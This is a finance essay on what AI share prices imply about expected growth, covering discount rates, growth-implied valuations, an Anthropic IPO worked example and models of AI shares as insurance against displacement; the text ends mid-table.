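# Are investors right that technological progress will not slow? How markets price transformative AI

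## What investors are betting on when they buy AI shares

A share is part-ownership of a company and gives its owner a claim on the company's future profits. "AI shares" loosely means shares in companies whose future profits depend heavily on artificial intelligence. These include chip designers such as Nvidia, owners of large data centres such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, and developers of AI models such as Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet* (Ming Lu, 2026) put the seven largest technology companies at 35 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Much of the money in an ordinary US index fund is therefore invested in these companies.

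Buyers of AI shares are paying mostly for future growth. In early December 2026, AI shares fell sharply after reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about $50 billion in annualised revenue. That is an enormous sum for a young company, but it had hardly grown in two months and was nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's own target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

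### Four claims in one

Commentators often sum up these investors' position as a belief that technological progress will not slow. In fact a buyer of AI shares needs four things to be true:

1. AI capability keeps improving.
2. The improvement raises output, so that the economy produces more, or better, than it otherwise would.
3. The extra output becomes profit for companies whose shares the investor can buy.
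4. The price the investor pays is below what that profit is worth.

Any of the four can be false while the others are true. Suppose each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true. The chance that all four are true would then be only 41 per cent (0.8⁴). The 80 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows why someone can be confident about the technology and still doubt the investment.

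Computing is the standard example of capability growing much faster than output. Timothy Taylor's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones attributes this to "weak links". Most work consists of many tasks that all have to be done, so the slowest task limits the whole. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output, and in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a talk based on this model, Jones calculated that infinite software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

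Economists who forecast AI's effects also treat capability and output as separate questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would progress. Another impressive model therefore does little to settle their disagreement.

Rising output does not guarantee profits. The internet outgrew even the more optimistic forecasts of the 1990s, yet many of that decade's favourite shares did badly, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. In early 2026 investors began to fear that AI would be good enough to ruin the software companies they already owned, and software shares dropped to a third below their recent peak. Pringle (2026), in *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout*, traced the losses to an earlier assumption that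 almost every technology company would win. Some developers also have duties that compete with profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares, commits the firm to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The claim about price is also separate. Investors who pay too much for a company's shares can lose money even if it leads its industry for decades.

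### Why progress might continue, and why it might slow

The argument for continued progress starts with income per person in the United States, which has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, an almost twentyfold increase. It fell off that path for a time around the Great Depression and the Second World War, then returned to it. Growth has continued partly because societies kept putting more effort into research. Jones (2025) likens this to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's story, who has to run faster and faster to stay in the same place.

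AI can do some of the research that improves it, an advantage that earlier inventions offered only in part. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software, and that a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* sets these figures beside the company's plans to sell shares. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of the company's business plan. If the loop closes, research effort no longer depends on how many researchers a company can hire. But lines of code measure effort, and a lab that writes eight times as much code may not make eight times as many discoveries.

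The case for a slowdown rests on the idea that people find the easy gains first, so research productivity, the gain per unit of effort, falls over time. The Red Queen supports this side too, because if constant growth takes ever more effort, growth falls once the effort stops rising. Effort needs inputs that can run short, including money. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the bank UBS calculated that capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, would take almost 100 per cent of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow, against a ten-year average of 40 per cent. To spend more than their cash flow, the companies have to borrow or sell new shares, so they depend on the same investors whose optimism is in question.

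The 150-year record is also less helpful to AI investors than it looks. Growth stayed at 2 per cent even as electricity, the combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Jones allows that these inventions may only have kept growth from falling, and that AI may do the same. The record is good evidence that progress continues but no evidence that it speeds up, and some share prices may be justified only if it does.

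*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through what people can consume or through a risk to human survival. By this definition, a system that proves hard theorems is not transformative until it makes people's lives much better or much worse. The paper also distinguishes belief in transformative AI from belief in profit opportunities that bring no widespread prosperity. An investor can buy Nvidia shares because they expect five good years of chip sales, without expecting transformative AI.

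Economists usually measure technical progress by total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a factory makes 3 per cent more with the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen by 3 per cent. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite two estimates of how much AI will add to annual TFP growth over a decade. Daron Acemoglu's is less than 0.1 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's is 0.7. After ten years, output would be at most about 1 per cent higher than it would be without AI on Acemoglu's figure, and about 7 per cent higher on Aghion and Bunel's. The estimates differ partly because Aghion and Bunel questioned Acemoglu's choices of data. Both date from 2024, before AI systems could carry out long pieces of work by themselves, so neither should carry much weight as a forecast now.

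### From future profit to today's price

A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime. The present value of a future payment is the sum that would grow into it:

$100 in ten years, at 5 per cent a year: 100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ = $61 today

$100 in ten years, at 8 per cent a year: 100 ÷ 1.08¹⁰ = $46 today

In theory, a share is worth the present value of everything the company will ever pay its owners. Investors calculate that value by discounting each future payment at the yearly return they require, called the discount rate.

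If the $100 comes after twenty years instead of ten, its present value at 8 per cent drops from $46 to $21. An investor can therefore be right about how much profit AI will bring and still lose more than half the value by being wrong about the date. Lu thinks investors in AI shares have the timing wrong, because they expect AI to make the wider economy more efficient by 2027 and Lu expects those gains much later. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

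The discount rate for a share has two main parts. One is the real interest rate, the rate on safe lending after expected inflation. On 4 December 2026, ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02 per cent; if lenders expected inflation of 2.5 per cent, the real rate was about 2.5 per cent. The other part is the equity risk premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds. In *Equity Risk Premiums (ERP)*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2022) calls it "the price of risk in equity markets". If the premium were 4.5 points, the real discount rate for shares would be about 7 per cent. No exchange quotes the premium, so analysts have to estimate it, and Damodaran finds their methods surprisingly haphazard.

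### What a price contains

A share price is the level at which buyers and sellers balance. Each of them may have a different future in mind, or only a guess about what the next buyer will pay. The expectation that financial writers often say a price "contains" or "reflects" is a kind of average of all these views, which analysts infer from the price.

Money sets the weights in that average. A fund manager with $10 billion who thinks a share too cheap can push its price up. A thousand AI engineers with $10,000 each have $10 million between them and will barely move it, however much they know. The argument for taking the average seriously anyway is that traders lose their own or their clients' money when they are wrong, a point that The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) makes by speaking of investors with "skin in the game". (Some economists go further and infer from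 this when transformative AI will or will not arrive, mostly from interest rates.)

Investors' attitudes to risk also affect how much weight they give each outcome when pricing a share, and the effect can be large. Suppose a share will be worth $200 if AI transforms the economy and $50 if it does not, and investors agree that the chance of transformation is 30 per cent. Ignoring interest, the average outcome is $95. If investors expect transformation to make them rich, so that an extra dollar would matter to them only half as much as it would without transformation, they will pay about $76. If they instead fear that AI will take their jobs, so that an extra dollar would matter twice as much, they will pay about $119, because the share works as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) builds a model of AI share prices on this insurance motive. Although investors believe the chance is 30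 per cent in both cases, an analyst who ignored attitudes to risk would infer 18 per cent from the lower price and 46 per cent from the higher one.

Economists write this compactly as

price = E[M × Y]

where Y is the payment, E means the average over possible futures, each counted by its probability, and M is the stochastic discount factor, the weight investors put on a dollar in each of those futures. M is higher where they expect to be poorer, and it also covers the ordinary discount for waiting. Since nobody observes M directly, every reading of a share price rests on an assumption about it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) draws the consequence for talk of an AI bubble: when an AI share looks too expensive, investors may have mispriced it, or the analyst may have left out some source of growth or misjudged the risk.

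The investment firm GMO (2026) argues that investors seldom try to predict important change and mostly assume that present conditions will continue. US shares sold for 7.5 times earnings in the recession of December 1974, and for 35 times record earnings in the boom of March 2000. If GMO is right, a high price for AI shares is mainly evidence that AI companies are doing well today. That would weaken the claim that investors know something about the future, though an analyst could still work out what growth would justify the price.

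### What a share mixes and a bond separates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that it is futile to infer expectations about AI from share prices. Some of their reasons concern who gets the profit. For example, a government might nationalise a company with transformative AI, or the company that builds it might not be publicly traded. Another reason is that good news about AI can raise the discount rate enough to lower share prices. In the simplest case, a share's price is P = D/r, the yearly payment divided by the discount rate. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 at 5 per cent. If good news raises the expected payment to $7.50 but also raises the discount rate to 8 per cent, the share falls to about $94, and an observer who saw only the price would think the news was bad.

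The sell-off of 4 December 2026 shows the same mixture in real prices. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell by more than 3.8 per cent, while the ten-year government yield slipped from 5.08 to 5.02 per cent. The lower yield alone would have raised the present value of a payment due in ten years by about half a per cent. The shares must therefore have fallen because investors expected lower profits, demanded a higher equity risk premium, or both, but share prices alone cannot show which.

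The lender knows a safe bond's payment in advance, so Y is 1 and the formula becomes price = E[M]. When the bond's price moves, investors have changed how they value future money, which is why Andrews and Farboodi chose to study government bonds. This inference works best with bonds that protect the lender against inflation, since an ordinary yield also moves with expected inflation. It also assumes that the government will certainly repay.

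Expectations about transformative AI should affect real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who think AI may kill everyone. Both expectations raise the real rate, because borrowers must offer more to attract savings. Greater uncertainty about future income lowers the rate, because people save more as a precaution. An analyst therefore can't tell from a bond yield alone whether a high real rate reflects optimism or fear. Bond yields also don't show which companies will earn the profits, which a buyer of AI shares needs to know.

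## How to work out the growth that share prices imply

An analyst can work out how much growth investors expect by starting from the share price and solving the present-value calculation for the growth that would justify it.

### One growth rate for ever

The simplest version assumes that a company's payout, meaning its dividends plus the money it spends on buying back its own shares, grows at the same rate for ever. If next year's payout is D, the discount rate r and the growth rate g, the share's present value is

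D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is below r, the terms shrink and the endless sum has a finite total:

price = D ÷ (r − g)

If a share costs 50 times next year's payout, D is 2 per cent of the price, so growth must be two percentage points below the discount rate. At r = 7 per cent, roughly the real rate estimated earlier for shares, payouts must grow 5 per cent a year for ever, on top of inflation. At r = 6 per cent, 4 per cent growth is enough.

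Small changes in expected growth cause large changes in the price. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) projected how much US households would cut their spending if the S&P 500 fell by 25, 35 or 50 per cent. With r still at 7 per cent, the share in the example would fall by the same percentages if expected growth dropped from 5 per cent to 4.3, 3.9 or 3 per cent, so its price could halve even while profits kept growing.

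The formula also helps identify growth claims that can't hold for ever. If payouts grow at 5 per cent and the economy at 2 per cent, payouts double as a share of the economy about every 24 years and eventually exceed the whole economy. Either the economy has to grow faster, as believers in transformative AI expect, or the fast growth in payouts has to come early and then fade.

### Fast growth first, slower growth later

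Analysts therefore usually assume that payouts grow quickly for a period, here ten years, and then at a modest constant rate. The value of the payouts after year ten is the terminal value.

Suppose next year's payout is $1, the share costs $50, r is 7 per cent and payouts grow 4 per cent a year after year ten. No neat formula gives the growth needed in the first ten years, so the analyst tries different rates until the total matches the price. At 9.4 per cent:

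- The payout reaches $2.24 in year ten, and the ten payouts together are worth $10.30 today.
- The payout in year eleven is $2.33. Growing at 4 per cent from then on, the later payouts are worth 2.33 ÷ (0.07 − 0.04), or about $78, at the end of year ten. Discounted over ten years, that is $39.60 today.

The two parts add up to $49.90, which is close enough. Nearly four fifths of the price is terminal value.

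Other assumptions give very different answers for the same share. The table shows the growth needed in the first ten years to justify a price of 50 times next year's payout:

| Discount rate | 4% growth after year ten | 3% after year ten | 2% after year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.0% | 8.4% | 11.5% |
| 7% | 9.4% | 12.6% | 15.1% |
| 8% | 13.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |

An investor in the top left corner needs only steady growth in payouts, with no burst, while one in the bottom right needs payouts to grow by more than 18 per cent a year for a decade. Both would pay $50, so an analyst can't tell from the price which of them is the typical buyer.

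Goldman Sachs estimated in 2026 that terminal value, here the value of payouts beyond year ten, makes up about 75 per cent of the value of the S&P 500. The index therefore depends heavily on the distant future. If investors came to see a one in ten chance that payouts would stop after ten years, it would lose about 7.5 per cent. But the 75 per cent figure is weak evidence of excitement about AI, because most of the value of shares comes from distant payouts even when investors expect ordinary growth. For example, a share whose payouts grow at a steady 4 per cent, discounted at 7 per cent, also has 75 per cent of its value beyond year ten, because (1.04 ÷ 1.07)¹⁰ is about 0.75.

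### The market in late 2026

The S&P 500 peaked in early October 2026 and then drifted down. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reported a Capital Economics forecast that by the end of 2027 the index would be 12 per cent below its early November level and 17 per cent below its peak. These figures imply that it had already fallen about 6 per cent from its peak by early November. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that US indexes hit seven-month lows on 19 November. At the start of December the S&P 500 closed at 7,409, according to *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

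By the end of October the index was up about 12 per cent on the year, while earnings were up almost 30 per cent (Carlson, 2026, *Earnings & Expectations*). The price of a dollar of earnings had therefore fallen by about 14 per cent (1.12 ÷ 1.30 = 0.86). At the start of the year, analysts expected the companies in the index to earn a little over $310 per unit of the index in 2026. By October they expected about $370, nearly 20 per cent more. With the index at 7,409, investors were paying about 20 times expected 2026 earnings, far below the 35 times that GMO gives for March 2000.

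The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE) divides the inflation-adjusted index by average real earnings over the previous ten years, so that one good or bad year doesn't distort it. On 20 November, Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) noted that CAPE was still very high, although forward price-earnings ratios, which use forecast earnings, had fallen a lot, especially for the seven largest technology companies.

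Both readings can be right, because the ratios divide the price by different measures of earnings. Suppose a company earned $100 in each of nine years and $200 in the tenth, and its shares are worth $3,000 in total. The price is 15 times the latest earnings but 27 times the ten-year average. Which ratio misleads depends on whether the higher earnings last. If they do, CAPE makes the company look too expensive; if they don't, the ordinary ratio makes it look too cheap. The Economist's *The stock market has become impossible to value* (2026) argues that soaring earnings have distorted the usual measures.

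To get from a price-earnings ratio to implied growth, the analyst needs one more number, the fraction of earnings that companies pay out. Suppose they pay out half. Then 20 times earnings is 40 times payouts, D is 2.5 per cent of the price, and at a 7 per cent discount rate payouts must grow 4.5 per cent a year. If companies pay out three quarters, the price is about 27 times payouts and growth of 3.25 per cent is enough. (Using this year's earnings in place of next year's overstates both growth rates slightly.)

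Companies fund that growth with the profit they keep. A company that keeps half its profit must earn 9 per cent a year on what it reinvests to grow at 4.5 per cent, while one that keeps a quarter must earn 13 per cent to grow at 3.25 per cent. The largest companies in the index now put much of the profit they reinvest into data centres, so the price of an ordinary index fund already depends on what the data centres will earn.

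Growth of 3.25 or 4.5 per cent for ever is well above the long-run 2 per cent growth of US income per person, but still far from explosive. At a 7 per cent discount rate, the price of the index as a whole seems to depend more on good profits lasting a long time than on a transformed economy.

### Why valuations may be high without faster growth

Some economists think they can explain high valuations without assuming a surge of optimism about AI. *Connecting Stock Market to Labor Market During the AI Boom* (Lansing and Nucera, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that four economic variables largely account for changes in CAPE since 1961, including most of its rise since 2022. The most important is the noncyclical rate of unemployment, an estimate of what unemployment would be if the economy were neither booming nor in a slump. Lansing and Nucera suggest that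 this rate is linked to share prices because hiring resembles investing. An employer pays now to recruit and train someone who will be useful for years, and values those future benefits much as a shareholder values future cash flows. When future benefits become more valuable today, employers hire more and share prices rise.

The result counts against the idea that CAPE has become disconnected from the rest of the economy. It is weaker evidence that shares are worth their price, because if the same expectations drive both hiring and share prices, the two will move together whether or not the expectations are correct. The sample is also effectively small. CAPE contains a ten-year average and noncyclical unemployment changes slowly, so 65 years of data provide only six or seven separate decades, and two slow series can track each other for that long by chance. A tougher test would estimate the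 relation on data up to 2021 and check whether it predicts the rise since.

US share valuations have been above their historical norms for 25 to 30 years, whether analysts compare them with dividends, earnings, output or the cost of replacing companies' capital. In *A Macroeconomic Perspective on Stock Market Valuation Ratios*, Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri argue that two changes in companies' costs together produce a lasting fall in earnings relative to share values: workers receive a smaller share of what companies produce, and companies invest relatively little. This can happen without any change in expected growth or in the return that investors expect.

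For example, a corporate sector might produce $100 a year. If its investors require returns three percentage points above its growth rate, its value is its annual payout divided by 0.03.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $100 |
| Wages | $65 | $60 |
| Wear and tear on capital | $15 | $15 |
| Earnings (output less wages and wear) | $20 | $25 |
| Total investment | $20 | $20 |
| Payout (output less wages and investment) | $15 | $20 |
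| Value (payout ÷ 0.03) | $500 | $667 |
| Value ÷ earnings | 25 | 26.7 |

When wages fall by $5 and investment stays the same, shareholders get the whole $5. Earnings rise by a quarter, but payouts rise by a third, and the sector's value rises in proportion to payouts, from 5 to 6.7 times output. An analyst who assumed that the sector still paid out 15 per cent of output would infer from this rise that expected growth had gone up by 0.75 percentage points, when it hadn't changed.

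AI could raise valuations in the same way if it let companies replace staff without investing much more. Income would then shift from workers to shareholders, even if total output grew no faster. But the largest technology companies probably don't fit this description, because they are investing enormous sums. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri therefore explain the high valuations of the past few decades better than they explain the price of a company that is rapidly building data centres.

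### A worked example: Anthropic

The payout formula is little use for a young company that keeps everything it earns. The analyst instead chooses a sale date, guesses how many dollars buyers will then pay per dollar of yearly revenue, and solves for the revenue that today's share price implies.

Anthropic's shares, which the company had sold at $83, began trading on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion for the same close. Dividing these values by the closing price gives about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares. The larger count matches the "fully diluted" value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83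 a share, above planned range* (2026). A fully diluted count includes shares that a company may still have to issue, for example to employees with share options. Those shares would also have a claim on future profits, so the larger count is safer to use.

Fortune reported from the company's November filing that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose an investor who buys at the first day's close wants 10 per cent a year for five years, receives no dividends, and then sells at six times revenue. The calculation has four steps:

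1. The company must be worth 1.75 × 1.1⁵ = $2.82 trillion in five years.
2. At six times revenue, it then needs revenue of $470 billion a year.
3. Its revenue now is 4 × $17 billion = $68 billion a year.
4. Revenue must therefore grow by (470 ÷ 68)^(1/5) − 1, or about 47 per cent a year.

The 10 per cent rate includes inflation, as do the revenue figures. With inflation at 2.5 per cent, it is equivalent to a real rate of about 7.3 per cent, slightly higher than the 7 per cent used above.

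By coincidence, revenue also grew about 47 per cent in the third quarter alone, according to Fortune's figures. At that quarterly rate, Anthropic would reach the calculation's five-year revenue target in five more quarters. But growth was slowing very quickly, from about 144 per cent the quarter before. The required growth rate also depends on the starting point. If fourth-quarter revenue came to $25 billion, reaching the five-year target from there would require growth of only 36 per cent a year.

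The multiple of six hides two guesses. A price of six times revenue could mean that the company keeps 20 per cent of revenue as profit and that buyers pay 30 times profit. Changing either number changes the growth required:

| Profit as a share of revenue in year five | Sale at 20 times profit | Sale at 30 times profit | Sale at 40 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% a year | 69% | 60% |
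| 20% | 60% | 47% | 39% |
| 30% | 47% | 36% | 28% |

The revenue needed in year five ranges from about $235 billion (bottom right) to $1.4 trillion (top left). The claim that the price "implies" 47 per cent growth is based on only one cell of this table.

The data firm PitchBook (2026) ran a calculation of this kind on Anthropic's $965 billion valuation from a private funding round in May. It concluded that, to justify that price, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI developer is mostly computing. PitchBook used data on computing use to estimate a second-quarter margin of about 44 per cent, but the 2030 revenue cannot yet be checked against any filing.

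PitchBook also found that a gross margin below 35 per cent would cut the company's fair value by 70 to 81 per cent. The effect is so large because research, salaries and other costs come out of the gross margin before any profit is left. If those costs take 25 per cent of revenue, a drop in gross margin from 45 to 35 per cent halves the profit, from 20 to 10 per cent of revenue. Investors would probably also pay less for each dollar of profit. For a company like this, the price of computing may matter to shareholders as much as the pace of progress in AI.

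The required growth rises once the investor allows for failure. The 10 per cent return is an average over possible futures, including some in which a rival wins or a government takes control. If there is a one in three chance that the shares end up worthless, the company has to be worth $4.2 trillion in the other cases, which requires revenue to grow about 60 per cent a year.

Issuing new shares can also raise the growth that investors need. In the flotation and a private sale to seven technology companies, Anthropic (2026) issued about 1.4 billion new shares, roughly 8 per cent of the diluted total, and raised almost $118 billion before fees. Selling shares at a fair price needn't hurt existing owners, since the company gets cash for them, but shares given to staff as pay bring in no cash. If staff shares increased the total by 3 per cent a year, the growth needed for a 10 per cent return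 would rise from 47 to 52 per cent.

The price soon moved away from $97. The shares fell to $73.85 in the last week of November and closed at $106.45 on the 30th, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they touched $124.17 and fell within minutes to $114.44, China's *National Business Daily* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reported. That was a loss of 5.45 per cent on the day, which implies that they had closed at about $121 the day before. With the same 10 per cent return and the same multiple of six, the growth required was 39 per cent a year at the November low and 54 per cent at the close of 3 December. Investors are unlikely to have learned enough in under two weeks to revise a five-year forecast that much. Some of the movement was probably noise or a change in the return they wanted, so a single day's price is a poor basis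 for claims about what investors expect.

### Peak profits and convenient discount rates

Analysts often get this calculation wrong by treating a very good year as a normal one. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real* that Peter Oppenheimer, Goldman's chief global equity strategist, sees no bubble in valuations but possibly one in earnings. If the 30 per cent rise in S&P 500 earnings during 2026 proved temporary, the index would be selling at about 26 times normal earnings instead of 20. With half of earnings paid out and a 7 per cent discount rate, its price would imply growth of 5.1 per cent a year instead of 4.5.

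This mistake is easy to make in an investment boom, because accounting rules have the seller record revenue immediately while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of chips that last five years, and the chip designer makes $60 of profit on the sale. In the first year the designer reports $60 of profit and the cloud company reports only $20 of cost, so their combined earnings rise by $40 before the chips have generated any revenue. In each of the next four years, the cloud company reports another $20 of cost, and the designer makes no new profit unless it sells more chips. Ma put the largest cloud companies' investment at $800 billion in 2026, double the year before. While spending grows at that pace, the market's total earnings are higher than they would be if spending levelled off. An analyst can correct for this by redoing the calculation with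 average earnings over several years, or with chip designers' profits at a level they could sustain without a boom.

Analysts may also be tempted to choose the discount rate last, because some rate will justify any price. If shares trade at 50 times payouts, an analyst who expects 3 per cent growth can defend the price by choosing r = 5 per cent. A sceptic can choose 9 per cent and claim that investors expect 7 per cent growth for ever.

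A subtler version of the mistake is to reason in a circle. Analysts often estimate the equity risk premium by putting a growth forecast and the current share price into the formula and solving for r. If they then use that premium to find the growth implied by the same price, they get their own forecast back. With 4 per cent growth and a price of 50 times payouts, r is 6 per cent, and at 6 per cent the price implies 4 per cent growth. The discount rate has to be estimated independently of the current price, for example from the yield on inflation-protected bonds plus a premium based on a long record of returns, and the analyst should choose a range for it before looking at the price. For AI shares, even that range may be too high if some investors hold them as insurance.

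## Why AI shares can be expensive without high expected growth

An analyst who infers expected growth from a share's price has to assume a required return and a single growth rate. Both assumptions can be wrong for AI shares. Investors may accept a lower return because the shares insure them against what AI could do to their own incomes. They may also be very unsure how fast an AI company will grow, which makes its shares worth more even when the average forecast is modest.

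### Shares as insurance against displacement

Displacement is the loss of income that existing workers and owners suffer when a new technology moves the gains to others. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) bases a theory of share prices on this loss. In the model, innovation exposes existing firms to new competitors and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Much of the gain goes to people who have not yet started their companies.

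Investors would have less to fear if they could own shares in every future company, but they can't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet. Google, for example, was founded in 1998, so nobody could invest in it in 1990. People who will found companies in 2040 also can't sign a contract today to share their wealth with those they will displace. The best investors can do is hold shares in existing companies that gain from innovation. They accept a low average return on these shares, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. In the first section's example, investors who feared for their jobs would pay $119 for a share worth $95 on average, an expected loss of 20 per cent.

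The theory also helps explain why "growth" shares, which are expensive relative to a company's assets or profits, have on average returned less than cheap "value" shares. This pattern is much older than AI. In the theory, growth shares provide the insurance, while value shares belong to the companies that newcomers displace. To judge whether displacement was large enough to matter, Gârleanu and his co-authors estimated how much consumption differs between generations of households, and found support for the model. The evidence is indirect, because generations also differ in schooling and in what they paid for their houses.

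### What a small chance of a singularity does to prices

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen of the US Federal Reserve Board applies this idea to AI. (AI agents wrote the paper, apart from its preface and most of one appendix, using an outline and a set of tests that Chen supplied.) In the model, a typical household receives part of everything the economy consumes, and the owners of private AI companies receive the rest. Total consumption normally grows by 2 per cent a year. Each year there is also a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity, with three effects:

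- Total consumption rises by 50 per cent, but the household's share of it halves. The household therefore consumes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much as before, a fall of 25 per cent.
- Publicly traded AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 per cent. Since total dividends also rise by half, AI dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level.
- Other companies' share of dividends falls from 85 to 68 per cent, so their dividends grow by only 20 per cent.

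An extra dollar is worth more to the household when the household is poorer. Economists call this value marginal utility. Chen sets risk aversion at 4, which makes marginal utility proportional to consumption to the power of −4. After consumption falls by 25 per cent, an extra dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much as before. AI shares pay their owners 3.2 times as much when each dollar is worth 3.2 times as much to them. The two effects multiply, so investors value AI dividends after a singularity about ten times as highly as they would based on its probability alone.

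The table gives some of the resulting price-dividend ratios, meaning the share price divided by a year's dividends:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes human extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI ratio ÷ other ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

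A 1 per cent yearly chance of a singularity is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as other shares, relative to dividends. The paper's shortcut formula would price AI shares at about 76 times dividends in this case, instead of 26.5. The formula overstates the price because it assumes every later singularity would raise AI dividends as much as the first, which is impossible once AI companies pay most dividends.

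Extinction risk narrows the valuation gap between AI shares and other shares because insurance is worthless if nobody survives to spend the payout. All shares lose value, but AI shares lose more because more of their value comes from dividends paid after a singularity.

Part of the gap comes from AI dividends growing faster on average, rather than from insurance. To separate the two effects, suppose the household kept its full share of consumption, so that a singularity made it 50 per cent richer. Solving the model again with a 1 per cent chance of a singularity and no extinction gives ratios of about 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for the others, compared with 9.5 for both if there were no chance of a singularity. The prospect of an AI boom would then make AI shares slightly cheaper, because the extra dividends would arrive when the household hardly needed them. Nearly all of the doubling therefore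 comes from the household's fear of losing out.

The model also shows how much insurance can lower the return that investors require. With a 1 per cent chance and no extinction risk, the expected return is about 7.3 per cent a year for AI shares and 9.9 per cent for the others. Even a difference of one percentage point can change an analyst's conclusions. In the earlier example of a share priced at 50 times next year's payout, lowering the required return from 7 to 6 per cent cut the annual growth needed in the first ten years from 9.4 to 4 per cent.

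Chen's absolute numbers are unrealistic. The same parameters imply a real interest rate of about 10 per cent, roughly four times the rate estimated earlier for December 2026, and this high rate makes all the ratios in the table very low. The results are also very sensitive to how bad the singularity is. In a harsher version, output rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves. Even a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of such a singularity makes the shares worth more than any finite price. Because the model can justify any price, it is only weak evidence that a particular price is right.

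The premium also depends on how much of the AI industry ordinary investors can buy. Most of the premium would disappear if households could also buy the private stakes. By that logic, Anthropic's flotation should have slightly reduced the insurance value of other AI shares, though many of the companies that will profit from AI may not exist yet. Government transfers would also reduce the premium, because investors who expected the state to tax AI owners and compensate everyone else would have less reason to pay extra for AI shares.

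### Why uncertainty about growth raises a share's value

Suppose two companies will each pay $1 a share next year, and investors require a return of 7 per cent a year. The first company's payout is certain to grow by 4 per cent a year for ever. The growth formula makes its share worth 1 ÷ (0.07 − 0.04), or about $33. The second company's payout is equally likely to grow by 2 or 6 per cent a year for ever. Its share is worth $20 at 2 per cent and $100 at 6 per cent, for an average of $60. Both companies have the same average growth rate, but the second company's share is worth 80 per cent more because its growth is uncertain. An analyst who saw the $60 price and assumed a single growth rate would conclude that investors expected growth of 5.3 per cent a year.

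This relationship is convex, meaning that each extra point of growth adds more value than the one before. A chance of faster growth therefore adds more value than an equal chance of slower growth takes away. Pastor and Veronesi (2002), in *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability*, based a theory of why young companies are expensive on this convexity. In their model, competition eventually removes a company's unusual profits, so very fast growth can't continue forever. A typical company that pays no dividends would sell for 1.41 times book value (roughly the owners' investment as recorded in its accounts) if investors knew its average profitability exactly. It would sell for 1.72 times book value if their estimate had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and 3.08 times if the standard deviation were 10 points.

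The size of the effect depends on how long the uncertainty about growth lasts and how wide it is. The table below keeps the 7 per cent discount rate and next year's payout of $1. In the last two rows, growth is uncertain for only ten years and then settles at 3 per cent:

| Possible growth rates | Average value | Value if the middle rate were certain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
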